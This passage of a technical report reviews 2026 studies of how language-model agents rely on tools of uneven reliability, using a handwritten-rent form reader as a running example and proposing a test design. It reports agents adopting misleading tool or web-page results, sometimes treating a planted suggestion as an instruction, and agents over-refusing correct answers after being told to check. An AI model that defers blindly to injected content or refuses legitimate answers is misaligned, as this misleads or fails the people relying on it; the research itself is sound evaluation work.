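An agent that can't spot a tool's errors may do better without the tool. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, compared how the same agent performed when its tool returned accurate results, misleading results or no information. Everything else, including the prompt and the available actions, stayed the same.

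| Task | Model | Accurate | No information | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Multi-step questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Fact-checking | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

(Scores are out of 100. For the multi-step questions, they measure how closely the words of the answer match the correct one.)

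The misleading tool was worse than no information in every row. From these scores it is possible to estimate how often a tool can mislead an agent before the agent would do better without it. If a tool misleads on a share *q* of tasks and is accurate on the rest, it is worth using as long as

q < (accurate − no information) / (accurate − misleading)

On the multi-step questions, the limit is 93% for Llama 3.1 8B, 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o has the lowest limit because it has the most knowledge of its own that wrong results can override.

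A tool can be below the limit on average and above it in its weak range. If a search tool misled GPT-4o on 5% of questions about large companies and 40% of questions about obscure ones, the agent should use it only for the large companies. (In practice it would probably know less about the obscure ones, which would raise the limit for them.)

The test was harsh because the tool returned misleading text throughout the run. When only the first search returned misleading text and later ones were accurate, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with 22.3 without information. It scored 9.5 with misleading pages on related topics, so the text did harm even when it wasn't obviously irrelevant.

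Simple remedies recovered little of the loss. Prompting the models to be sceptical added 1.4 to 5.7 points. Accepting a result only when two queries gave similar text raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by up to 5.9 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by up to 4.8, because Llama had almost no knowledge to fall back on when it rejected a result. Qwen2.5-7B expressed doubt more often in runs that went on to fail, so expressing doubt wasn't a remedy either.

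These models are all old, but an agent using the form reader also needs an alternative when it rejects a result. If it rejects the £710, it can't answer from memory, so it has to ask someone or leave the field blank. When an error costs £1,000, either option is cheaper than accepting what the tool read from the handwriting.

### Errors that nothing in the result reveals

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, the newest models in this research, on a task with no visible clues that a result was wrong. Agents asked a service how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The faulty service might ignore a condition and return a plausible count. Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of runs with a fault, Terra in 62.3% and Luna in 59.0%. Seven open models averaged 74.0%.

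Agents could detect these faults only by running extra queries. The number of records that meet a condition and the number that don't should add up to the total. When the GPT-5.6 models had to run this check themselves, they gave wrong counts in only 2.5% to 6.9% of faulty runs. But they also stopped answering most questions when there was no fault, and Sol's accuracy on those tasks fell from 98.6% to 29.2%.

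In the next test, software outside the agent ran the check. When the software only attached a warning to counts that failed, Sol still gave a wrong count in 11.3% of faulty runs, Terra in 53.9% and Luna in 63.2%. The open models were wrong in 70.1%, although their stated confidence had dropped by more than half. A prompt that allowed them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced their error rate to 18.2%, so part of the problem was that agents had treated a number as required.

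When the software withheld the failed count instead, each of the three GPT-5.6 models gave a wrong count in at most 1.4% of faulty runs and got at least 95.8% of fault-free tasks right. This supports using a gate, although it mostly prevented wrong answers without finding the right ones. The gate also depended on a rule that any correct count must satisfy. For a rent, the nearest equivalent is a check against the annual figure. If the applicant hasn't given one, the only reason to doubt £710 may be that the field is handwritten and the reader is known to be weak on handwriting.

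## Whether agents rely less on a source they are told is weak

A tool description's warning about handwriting helps only if the agent treats handwritten values differently from typed ones. In the closest experiments, researchers tell a model how often a source is right and measure how much the source's suggestion changes the model's answer.

### How far a stated accuracy should move an answer

Suppose a question has four options and a predictor suggests option X. The predictor is right with probability *r*, and when it is wrong it picks one of the three wrong options at random. If X is the right answer, the predictor names it with probability *r*. If X is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − *r*)/3. By Bayes' rule, an agent that believes this description should multiply its odds on X by the ratio of the two:

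new odds = old odds × 3r / (1 − r)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, so the log-odds of X should shift by

Δ = ln( 3r / (1 − r) )

At *r* = 25% the shift is zero, because the predictor is no better than a random guess. Below 25% the shift is negative, so the suggestion is evidence against X. Suppose an agent thinks X is 40% likely before the predictor suggests it. The agent should keep that estimate if the predictor is right 25% of the time, lower it to about 10% if the predictor is right 5% of the time, and raise it to about 94% if the predictor is right 88% of the time.

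A rent has far more than four possible values, and a document reader's mistakes aren't random, so the agent has to compare specific possible rents. Suppose the reader returns £710 for 88% of handwritten rents that are £710 and for 9% of those that are £110. A result of £710 then multiplies the odds that the rent is £710 rather than £110 by about 10. For typed rents, if the rates were 99% and 0.5%, the same result would multiply those odds by about 200.

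In both cases £710 is probably still the best single guess. An agent that takes the warning seriously should be less confident in the handwritten figure and quicker to check it or decline to use it, but should not substitute another number. Most of the experiments below measure only whether a model's answer changes, so they would not detect an agent that kept the figure and asked a clerk.

### Small models that followed a useless source

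*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) compared two small open models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, with the Bayesian benchmark. The researchers told the models exactly how the predictor worked, including that it chose at random among the wrong options when it erred, and then gave them its prediction. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions 200 times at each declared accuracy, reasoning in writing before each answer. Only the declared accuracy changed, so the suggested option for each question stayed the same.

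| Declared accuracy | Correct shift in log-odds | Gemma's shift | Qwen's shift | Gemma chose the suggestion | Qwen chose the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | – | – | – | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | −∞ | +1.72 | +2.00 | 73% | 79% |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 | 71% | 84% |
| 25% | 0 | +1.59 | +2.70 | 72% | 85% |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 | 72% | 87% |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 | 73% | 90% |
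| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 | 75% | 94% |
| 99% | +5.69 | +1.95 | +4.31 | 76% | 95% |

If a predictor is never right, its suggestion must be wrong, yet both models chose the suggested option much more often than they chose the same option without a suggestion. Document readers are usually well above chance, so the lower rows are more relevant to them. As the stated accuracy rises from 75% to 99%, the odds of choosing the suggestion should grow 33-fold. They grew by a factor of 2.7 for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma, so these models would treat a reader that is 88% accurate much like one that is 99% accurate.

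The models moved away from an option when the text rejected it directly. After "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)", the average shift was −3.1 for Qwen and −1.5 for Gemma. So they could use negative advice, but they didn't infer from a low percentage that advice was negative.

Direct warnings reduced the models' reliance on a weak source but did not eliminate it. Guo and colleagues put a suggested answer in a mock web page and, in some runs, told the model that the page was untrusted and not to rely on its answer. This warning roughly halved the shift toward the suggestion. For Qwen, the shift fell from 3.67 to 1.71 when the page quoted a professor and from 2.01 to 0.99 when it quoted the user's dog. Even a suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" shifted both models slightly toward it, by 0.44. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated such a suggestion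 as an instruction.

Training may be part of the cause. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a very small model for following two sources equally, one informative and one uninformative. The model learned to follow both, but followed the informative one more. The same could happen in larger models if developers reward them for following whatever the prompt contains. The researchers could not check this because they had no training records for Qwen or Gemma.

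### Larger models and stated accuracy

Both of those models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones often respond more sensibly. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested four models on questions in English and four Indian languages. When a model answered correctly, they asked the question again and added that a source "correct N% of the time" had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often the model switched to that option.

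| Model | Source 20% reliable | Source 50% reliable | Source 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma relied less on a source when its stated accuracy was lower. GPT-5.4 did so only slightly, and Qwen followed good and bad sources at the same rate. The questions had up to ten options, so even a source that is right 20% of the time can be better than chance.

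Gemma's 58.6% may be reasonable, although it looks like the worst result in the table. With ten options and random errors, a suggestion from a 90% reliable source multiplies the odds of the suggested option over the model's own answer by 81. A model that was 90% sure of its own answer, with its remaining doubt spread evenly over the other nine, would be exactly undecided between the two. GPT-5.4's steadiness helped it here because the source was always wrong, but it would have lowered its accuracy with a source that really was 90% reliable. Ravikiran and Vohra turned extended reasoning off where they could, so the models may do better or worse with it on.

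Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran a similar test on four newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. These models also followed a wrong suggestion more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. They were particularly ready to accept the result of a lookup tool, and most were nearly as ready to accept it when a user merely reported that a tool had returned it. The description "tool result" therefore seems to make models more likely to accept a claim, and a warning about handwriting would have to overcome that effect.

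Reducing trust in one source can also reduce trust in others. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to defer to the user, the models also became less willing to follow experts, textbooks and tools, which the instructions didn't mention. The same pattern appeared between models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion less often than Sonnet 5 did (21% of the time versus 78%), and it also adopted a trustworthy source's suggestion less often (27% versus 98%). In half of these questions the suggestion was right and the model's first answer was wrong, so by rejecting suggestions Opus 5 often left a mistake uncorrected. Similarly, a warning that a tool is less accurate on handwriting might make an agent doubt the tool's results for typed fields.

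### Knowing that a source is weak without acting on it

Agents sometimes fail to use a warning because they misjudge the source, and sometimes because their judgment doesn't affect their answer. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, a 2026 study of how models use a source's track record, three Qwen models with 27 billion parameters identified the source with the better record at least 99% of the time. Yet when the experimenters swapped the two sources' records, the models' choices changed by at most 4 percentage points. Other models that were equally good at identifying the better source changed their choices much more.

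Misjudging the source mattered more in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026). When models first rated each source, how far they changed their beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with the source's actual reliability, but at 0.46 with their own ratings. Publishing a measured error rate could help correct those ratings. But bigger and newer models were no better at adjusting to reliability, although they were better at telling true claims from false ones.

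*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) reports an extreme gap between judgment and action. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve models logic puzzles with proposed solutions that broke the rules. When the models only had to check a solution and could show their working, eleven of them rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones. When the models were solving the puzzle and received the same solutions as suggestions, they adopted 93% to 100% of those they had rejected. Finding a valid solution is much harder than checking one, so the models may have had few alternatives. Similarly, an agent that has only one reading of a handwritten rent may judge the figure doubtful and use it anyway.

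### Labels on search results

Yang and colleagues tested reliability labels on real tool calls. In their search task, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, attached a label to the results, and told six models to consider the label.

| Label on the wrong results | Average adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability 0.50 | 71.8% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
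| Low reliability | 70.3% |
| High reliability | 74.9% |

Compared with no label, "Low" reduced adoption by 5.1 percentage points. Part of this drop may come from the instruction to consider labels, which the unlabelled runs lacked. For GPT-OSS-20B, every label lowered adoption, even "High", which took it from 81.4% to 74.6%. The difference between "Low" and "High" is therefore a better measure of whether the label's meaning mattered. It averaged 4.6 points, ranging from 0.9 for GPT-5.4-mini to 7.4 for GPT-OSS-20B. The average difference between the numeric labels 0.10 and 0.95 was only 2.2 points, so the wording of a label affected adoption slightly more than a number did.

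Naming a source had about as much effect as rating it. Average adoption was between 71.1% and 72.4% when results were labelled as coming from Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X.

These effects are small for labels that ought to make a large difference. But the models adopted some of the wrong results on questions they couldn't answer from memory, where rejecting the result would have left them without an answer. The labels also appeared only on wrong results, so the test doesn't show whether "Low" would have made agents reject correct ones too. Each label described the search results as a whole, whereas a warning about handwriting applies to only some of a tool's results.

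### A classifier that is weaker for some papers

Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents a tool whose accuracy actually varied with the input. The agents had to assign research papers to one of 40 subjects. The tool was a graph neural network, a model that classifies an item from its own features and those of the items linked to it, here papers connected by citations. The linked papers reinforce the right answer if most of them share the subject of the paper being classified, but add misleading evidence if they are on other subjects.

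The main agent, Qwen2.5-7B, could make up to six tool calls for each paper. One call returned the network's predicted subject with a confidence score. Another returned an anomaly score, with a note that a higher score meant the prediction was more likely to be wrong. A third estimated how likely the paper was to be linked to a given neighbour. Two comparison setups used the same language model, one with a different tool, which listed the known subjects of linked papers, and one with no tool. The table gives the percentage of papers each setup classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

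| Linked papers on the same subject | Network alone | Agent with the network | Agent with neighbours' subjects | Agent with no tool | At least one of the three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30 | 29 | 13 | 16 | 41 |
| 30% to 70% | 44 | 44 | 40 | 20 | 62 |
| 70% or more | 71 | 71 | 81 | 42 | 93 |

The agent gave the same answer as the network for 97.6% of papers in the first two groups and 99.2% in the third. It made exactly one tool call in 83% of cases. It normally took the predicted subject and never requested the anomaly score, which was meant to flag likely errors. The instructions told it to consult tools before answering, which explains why it called the network but not why it usually stopped after one call.

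Wang and Vemuri used an "oracle gap" to measure how much accuracy this deference loses. The gap is the accuracy of an imaginary oracle, which is right whenever at least one of the three agents is, minus the accuracy of the agent with the network. It was 12.0, 18.4 and 22.0 percentage points in the three groups.

The gap overstates what a more careful agent could have gained. The agent with the network didn't have the tool that listed neighbours' subjects, so it couldn't have switched to that tool. The oracle's score also includes lucky guesses, because the oracle chooses after seeing the correct answer.

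The agent also most needed to distrust the network outside its weak range. For papers with few neighbours on the same subject, the network was right only 30% of the time, but both alternatives were much worse. Its accuracy was highest in the group where a simple lookup did better. An agent that relied less on the network wherever its accuracy was low would have made more mistakes, unless it had a better alternative there.

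Larger versions of Qwen2.5 deferred to the network more. On average, the version with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with it 60% of the time, the 3-billion version 97% and the 7-billion version 98%. Two 7-billion-parameter models from other families, Mistral and OLMo-2, agreed with it 53% and 60% of the time, so near-total deference may be partly specific to Qwen. Disagreeing didn't help them, though, as they got 32% and 36% of papers right, while the network alone got 49% of the same papers.

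All of these models are small and old. The agent also never learned that the network's accuracy depended on the neighbours, so the experiment shows how an agent treats a tool with uneven accuracy by default, not how it responds to a warning. A direct warning would have been hard to write, because nobody can tell whether a paper's neighbours share its subject without knowing the paper's subject. A warning about handwriting would be easier to write, because handwriting is visible on the page.

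### A gate that helped in one range and hurt in others

Wang and Vemuri then used a gate instead of the agent to choose between two answers. If the known subjects of the linked papers agreed closely enough, the gate used the answer from the agent that was given the neighbours' subjects. Otherwise, it used the answer based on the network.

When most of a paper's neighbours were on the same subject as the paper, accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, about half of the possible gain. It fell from 44% to 41% in the middle group and from 29% to 18% in the group with the smallest share of same-subject neighbours, probably because a paper's neighbours can agree with each other but all be on a different subject from the paper. Overall, accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%. A single early run had shown a gain of about seven points, but this disappeared over five runs.

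A trained gate did no better than a simple one with a properly chosen threshold. The trained gate used four signals: the neighbours' agreement, the network's confidence, the number of links and how far the neighbours disagreed with the network. To see whether a better gate was possible, the researchers used held-back papers to estimate the best accuracy these signals allow. Two methods gave estimates of 50.8% and 53.7%, compared with 48.1% for the agent and 65.6% for the oracle. The signals could therefore recover about a sixth to a third of the possible gain. On a second collection, of Wikipedia articles about computer science, they could recover 12% to 14%.

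The anomaly score wasn't one of the four signals, and including it might have raised that limit. Even so, the result suggests that a plausible sign of weakness won't always make a good gate. An office should test on its own forms whether the sign it plans to use, such as handwriting, predicts the reader's errors well enough, and whether the alternative is more accurate on forms with that sign.

### When a source does more harm than good

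Kawada and Kellis prove a theorem about how reliable a source must be to help a particular model. Let *G* be the model's accuracy on its own, *P₊* its accuracy when the source suggests a right answer and *P₋* its accuracy when the source suggests a wrong one. If the source is right with probability *r*, the model's accuracy with the source is rP₊ + (1 − r)P₋. Provided that right suggestions help more than wrong ones, this is higher than *G* only when

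r > (G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

This is the earlier limit on how often a tool can mislead an agent, expressed as a minimum accuracy. For example, GPT-4o's limit of 21% means that it needed search to be accurate at least 79% of the time.

How accurate a source must be to be worth consulting depends on how well the model does without it. In arithmetic tests, a wrong suggestion close to the true value raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems the model almost never solved alone, so even a source that was always wrong in this way helped. On problems the model solved 76.3% of the time alone, such a suggestion cut accuracy to 22.4%. If a right suggestion would have raised accuracy on these problems to 98%, the source had to be right more than 71% of the time to help.

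For all nine models in these tests, a moderately reliable source helped on some problems and hurt on others, so no rule based only on the source can be best for every problem. Still, when the source was right 80% of the time, always consulting it did at most 9.5 percentage points worse than the best rule, while never consulting it did 18 to 35 points worse.

The theorem can handle reliability that varies by input, as long as someone measures all four quantities for each kind. Kawada and Kellis make a similar extension themselves, for a source that tends to fail on the same problems as the model. Suppose an agent can look at the scanned form as well as call the reader, with these invented accuracies:

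| Field | Agent alone | Reader is right | Reader is wrong | Accuracy the reader needs | Accuracy it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 97% | 99.5% | 20% | 96.9% | 99% |
| Handwritten | 90% | 98% | 20% | 89.7% | 88% |

The agent should use the reader for typed fields and read handwritten ones itself. If it compared the reader's average accuracy of 96.8% with a single threshold, it would make the same choice for both.

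The theorem doesn't cover how far an agent should discount a result it has seen. It assumes that the model's response to right and wrong suggestions stays the same whatever the source's actual reliability. If a warning made the agent more sceptical of handwritten values, *P₊* and *P₋* would both change and would have to be measured again. The theorem also counts only right answers, so leaving a field blank is never the better choice under it. An agent that can't see the page has a *G* of nearly zero, so by this standard almost any reader is worth using, even when a wrong rent costs £1,000.

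### Learning reliability from feedback

An agent can learn a tool's weakness from experience instead of reading about it. In BaRe-Mem (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026), a central model consults several advisers and keeps a record of how reliable each one is on different kinds of question. The system distinguishes kinds by the model's internal representation of the question, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar questions, so the kinds don't have to be defined in advance.

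For each adviser *k*, BaRe-Mem learns a set of weights *wₖ* and calculates a score:

score = wₖ · (question) + w_c · (answer) + w₀

The first term estimates how reliable this adviser is on questions like this one. The second is based on signs of reliability in the answer itself, and the third is a constant. Whenever someone verifies an answer, the system adjusts the weights by Bayesian regression, changing them more when it has little similar evidence. It then converts the score into a probability of being right, which starts at 50% and stays close to that until evidence arrives.

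These probabilities have two uses. The model pays less attention to advisers with lower ones, and it decides whether to use advice at all. Let *T* be the highest probability among the advisers, *κ* the model's estimated chance of being right alone, *ρ* its accuracy with trustworthy advice and *δ* the accuracy it loses with bad advice. The model consults if

T(ρ − κ) ≥ (1 − T)δ

As in the theorem, a more competent model needs a better source to make consulting it worthwhile. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, a model that would be right 60% of the time on its own should consult the source if *T* is at least 0.4. If the model would be right 80% of the time, *T* has to be at least 0.67.

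Feng and colleagues tested this by replacing a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent wrong ones. On the harder group of tasks, Qwen3-14B scored 66.5% alone. Without BaRe-Mem, the model always saw the advice, and its accuracy fell from 69.8% with no replacements to 50.6% when all the answers were misleading. With BaRe-Mem, its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.6%, and it consulted the advisers on 21% of questions, down from 90%. Verified answers to about 170 questions, fewer than 1% of the total, were enough for a clear improvement.

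Of the approaches in this section, BaRe-Mem comes closest to handling reliability that varies by input, because it estimates each adviser's accuracy separately for different questions. In a further test, an agent that used these estimates to assign parts of a task to other agents completed more tasks than one that used those agents' overall success records.

BaRe-Mem would still need adapting for the form reader. If the agent receives only the text "£710", its representation of the question doesn't show that the field was handwritten, so the system couldn't learn to distinguish handwritten fields from others. The agent would also have to receive the page or the type of field. BaRe-Mem also changes the model's internal attention, which an office can't do with a model it uses through a commercial service.

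The office can at least afford the feedback, since 170 verified fields would cost £340 at £2 a check, and it may already have 1,000 verified fields from testing the reader. If the office knows that handwriting is the problem, a table with two error rates is a simpler way to do the same thing. A learned record is more useful for weaknesses that nobody has thought to list, such as one applicant's unusual way of writing a 7.

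## How to test an agent's handling of uneven tools

An ordinary benchmark score can't show whether an agent treats handwritten values more carefully than typed ones, or whether it does so because of the documentation. An office choosing an agent needs to know both.

### Why task success is not enough

Suppose a check catches 90% of errors, as in the cost examples. Of every 1,000 fields, an agent that copies everything from the form reader gets 968 right, one that checks only handwriting gets about 990 right, and one that checks everything gets about 997 right. Checking everything has the highest task success, but when an error costs £50, its total cost is £2,160, compared with £920 for checking only handwriting.

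Scoring by task success also gives full credit for lucky results. An agent that accepts a correct rent of £710 may have checked it against the annual figure, or it may accept whatever the reader returns. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy can't distinguish an agent that fails on predictable tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. An office can prepare for predictable failures by sending those forms to a clerk.

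If a test includes only wrong tool results, an agent that rejects everything gets a perfect score. Liu and colleagues avoided this for refusals by using paired tasks, and Yang and colleagues avoided it by also measuring accuracy when the tool was right.

### What the test should vary

The following design is a proposal that combines parts of published experiments.

| What varies | Settings | Question |
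|---|---|---|
| Input | Typed or handwritten | Does the agent treat the weak range differently? |
| Result | Right or wrong | Does it tell errors from correct values? |
| Reliability information | Absent, correct or swapped | Does it use the documentation? |
| Harm from an error | £50 or £1,000 | Does it take more care when more is at stake? |

This gives 24 combinations. The tester prepares a typed and a handwritten copy of each form with the same rent, and uses the same wrong value for both. Each run covers one field, so the agent can't work out the reader's accuracy from earlier fields. The agent also needs options it can actually use, such as paying a clerk £2 to check a value or making a phone call for £10, and it needs to know what they cost.

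With 200 forms in each combination, the test takes 4,800 runs, and a difference between two rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 50 forms, the margin is about 20 points. Using the same forms in every combination should narrow both margins.

Parts of this design come from several studies. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues changed only a source's stated accuracy and kept its suggestion the same. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) ran the same model on the same task with and without a fault.

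*RATED* (2026) introduces EcoAgent, a benchmark that gives each tool a reliability score and injects failures. The score is based on the tool's source, its documentation and whether its name matches its description, not on how often its results are right. *It's LIT! Reliability-Optimized LLMs with Inspectable Tools* (2025) tests whether models choose tools that are reliable and easy to inspect. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), the closest to this report's subject, evaluates how well models calibrate their reliance on imperfect partners.

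### Swapping the reliability information

An agent that checks handwriting and accepts typed text may be following the tool's documentation, or it may be assuming that handwriting is hard to read. To find out, the tester swaps the two error rates, so that the documentation gives 12% for typed fields and 1% for handwritten ones. An agent that follows the documentation will now check the typed fields.

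Let *g* be the share of handwritten fields the agent checks minus the share of typed fields it checks. The tester measures *g* with correct and with swapped information:

effect of documentation = (g with correct information − g with swapped information) / 2

effect of assumptions = (g with correct information + g with swapped information) / 2

Suppose an agent with correct documentation checks 80% of handwritten fields and 10% of typed ones, a gap of 70 points. When the documentation swaps the accuracy of the two field types, the agent checks 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 points. The documentation therefore accounts for 20 of the original 70 points, and the agent's own assumptions account for the other 50. Without the swapped condition, a tester might have attributed all 70 points to the documentation.

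The swapped information doesn't have to be false. The tester controls the reader's results, so the tester can score the agent on the assumption that 12% of typed fields and 1% of handwritten ones are wrong. An agent that believes the description then isn't penalized for it.

But a sensible agent may doubt documentation that contradicts what it has learned about handwriting. The tester should repeat the comparison with a distinction that the agent has no prior expectations about, such as two versions of the form with different reference numbers. If the agent follows the documentation for the form versions but not for handwriting, it can use reliability information but gives more weight to its own assumptions.

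### What to measure

The tester calculates five rates separately for typed and handwritten fields:

- *adoption* = wrong results the agent used / wrong results it received
- *false rejection* = right results it discarded or replaced / right results it received
- *checking* = results it checked / results it received
- *specific warnings* = results it passed on with a warning about that value / results it passed on
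- *refusal* = results it declined to use / results it received

Half the results in the test are wrong, which is far more than in real work. For checks and refusals, the tester should therefore measure the rate on right and wrong results separately and combine them using the range's real error rate *p*:

rate = p × (rate on wrong results) + (1 − p) × (rate on right results)

If an agent checks 60% of wrong handwritten values and 30% of right ones, it checks 45% overall in a test where half the values are wrong. In real work, where 12% of handwritten values are wrong, it would check 33.6%. The same correction applies to the rate of warnings, with *p* as the share of wrong values among those the agent passes on.

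The sixth measure is the cost of the agent's choices:

excess cost = agent's total cost − cost of the best policy available from the same information

The total cost includes checks, refusals and the harm from remaining errors, as in the earlier cost formula. When an error costs £50, an agent that knows only the reader's average accuracy and accepts everything has no excess cost, because that is the best policy given what it knows. It could have saved £680 per thousand fields if it had known both error rates, but that loss is due to the missing documentation. If the agent checks handwriting anyway, its excess cost is negative, so its assumptions were useful.

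### Two agents with equal accuracy

Suppose two agents each process 10,000 fields, of which 2,000 are handwritten. Both have the correct error rates, and an error costs £50. Agent A checks all the handwritten fields and no others. Agent B checks three quarters of each kind. Neither agent rejects a right value, adds a warning or declines a field. (The figures are invented.)

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
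|---|---|---|
| Fields right | 98.96% | 98.96% |
| Typed fields checked | 0% | 75% |
| Handwritten fields checked | 100% | 75% |
| Wrong typed values adopted | 80 of 80 | 26 of 80 |
| Wrong handwritten values adopted | 24 of 240 | 78 of 240 |
| Cost of checks | £4,000 | £15,000 |
| Harm from remaining errors | £5,200 | £5,200 |
| Excess cost | £0 | £11,000 |

Both agents leave 104 errors, but B makes almost four times as many checks. At these prices, A is right to leave typed fields unchecked, because checking them would cost more than the harm it prevented. A therefore adopts every wrong typed value, which looks bad only if the cost of checking is ignored.

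A's advantage depends on how much an error costs. When an error costs £1,000, the best policy is to check typed fields and decline handwritten ones, which costs £44,000 in total. If neither agent changed its behaviour, A would cost £108,000 and B £119,000. A test with only £50 errors would give A a perfect score and would not reveal this failure to adapt.

### Testing stated confidence

Some agents also state how confident they are, and an office may want to use those statements to decide which forms need a clerk. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, survey research on this subject and propose a way to test such statements during a task. At each step, the agent gives the probability that it will eventually succeed. The tester groups these statements by stated confidence and compares each group with what happened:

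calibration error = Σ (nₘ / n) × | share that succeeded − average stated confidence |

Here *nₘ* is the number of statements in group *m* and *n* is the total. Lin and colleagues warn against relying on this figure alone. Their protocol also asks testers to:

- report the signed gap at each step, meaning stated confidence minus the success rate
- report the Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome) and the AUROC
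- compare the agent's confidence with a simple prediction based only on the number of steps so far
- estimate margins of error by resampling whole runs, because all the steps in a run share one outcome

The table gives the protocol's results for four combinations of model and task. HotpotQA consists of factual questions that require several searches, and ALFWorld is a simulated household with up to 50 steps per task. The gaps are in percentage points, and positive numbers mean overconfidence.

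| Model | Task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four were overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's result for that stage comes from only 13 statements. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (71.7% against 65.7%), but its calibration error was about twice as large. Adjusting Qwen2.5-32B's confidence after the fact cut its overall calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but left its overconfidence late in the task almost unchanged.

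In ALFWorld, the number of steps taken so far predicted success better than the agent's own confidence did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the AUROC was 0.755 for step count and 0.533 for confidence. For Llama, it was 0.768 for step count and 0.293 for confidence. Llama's confidence did worse than chance, so ignoring it would have been better than relying on it. On HotpotQA, Gemini's stated confidence predicted success better than step count did, so the result depends on the model and task.

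None of these experiments varied a tool's reliability by input, but their protocol is easy to adapt. The form reader reports 96.8% confidence on every field, which is 2.2 points too low for typed fields and 8.8 points too high for handwritten ones. The overall average hides both errors, so a tester should report the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each type of field. The tester should also compare the agent's confidence with a table that gives 99% for typed fields and 88% for handwritten ones. If the agent's confidence isn't more accurate than the table, the office should use the table.

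Lin and colleagues also found that early mistakes were hard to recover from. In ALFWorld, the first mistake came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models were about 85% confident in that action. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the mistake. Yet it completed the task in only 10% of them for Qwen and 8% for Llama, because undoing the damage had used up too many steps. A test of the form reader should therefore record both whether and when the agent checks a value.

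### Measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on GAIA, a set of research tasks, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. Calibration improved in recent models, but their ability to tell their successes from their failures did not improve consistently, and on GAIA it got worse in some of the newest models.

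Their measure of consistency is useful for the form reader. The tester repeats each task several times, and if *s* is the share of successful runs, the task scores

(2s − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A tester can use the same score to measure how consistently the agent checks results. An agent that checks the same handwritten rent in three runs out of five scores 0.04, so applicants with identical forms could get different treatment. Testers have to report the checking rate with the score, because an agent that never checks also scores 1.

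The fault robustness score is accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1, but this is weak evidence about how they handle silent errors, because none of the injected faults were plausible wrong values. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures made up 90% of them. In the published outline of the code, the testing software retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. If the experiments followed that outline, only about one fault in ten reached the agent.

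Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Likewise, a good average with the form reader at £50 should not offset bad decisions at £1,000.

### What OpenAI's tests of its Model Spec cover

A developer that publishes rules for its models can test whether the models follow them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that OpenAI released in March to test 225 specific points in its Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scores each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response passes if its median score is at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

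The prompts are text-only conversations, some of which can include tool messages. Guo and Wolfe list agentic settings and tool use among the planned additions, and write that OpenAI measures agentic behaviour internally with other tests. The published scores therefore don't show whether a model would check a handwritten rent figure.

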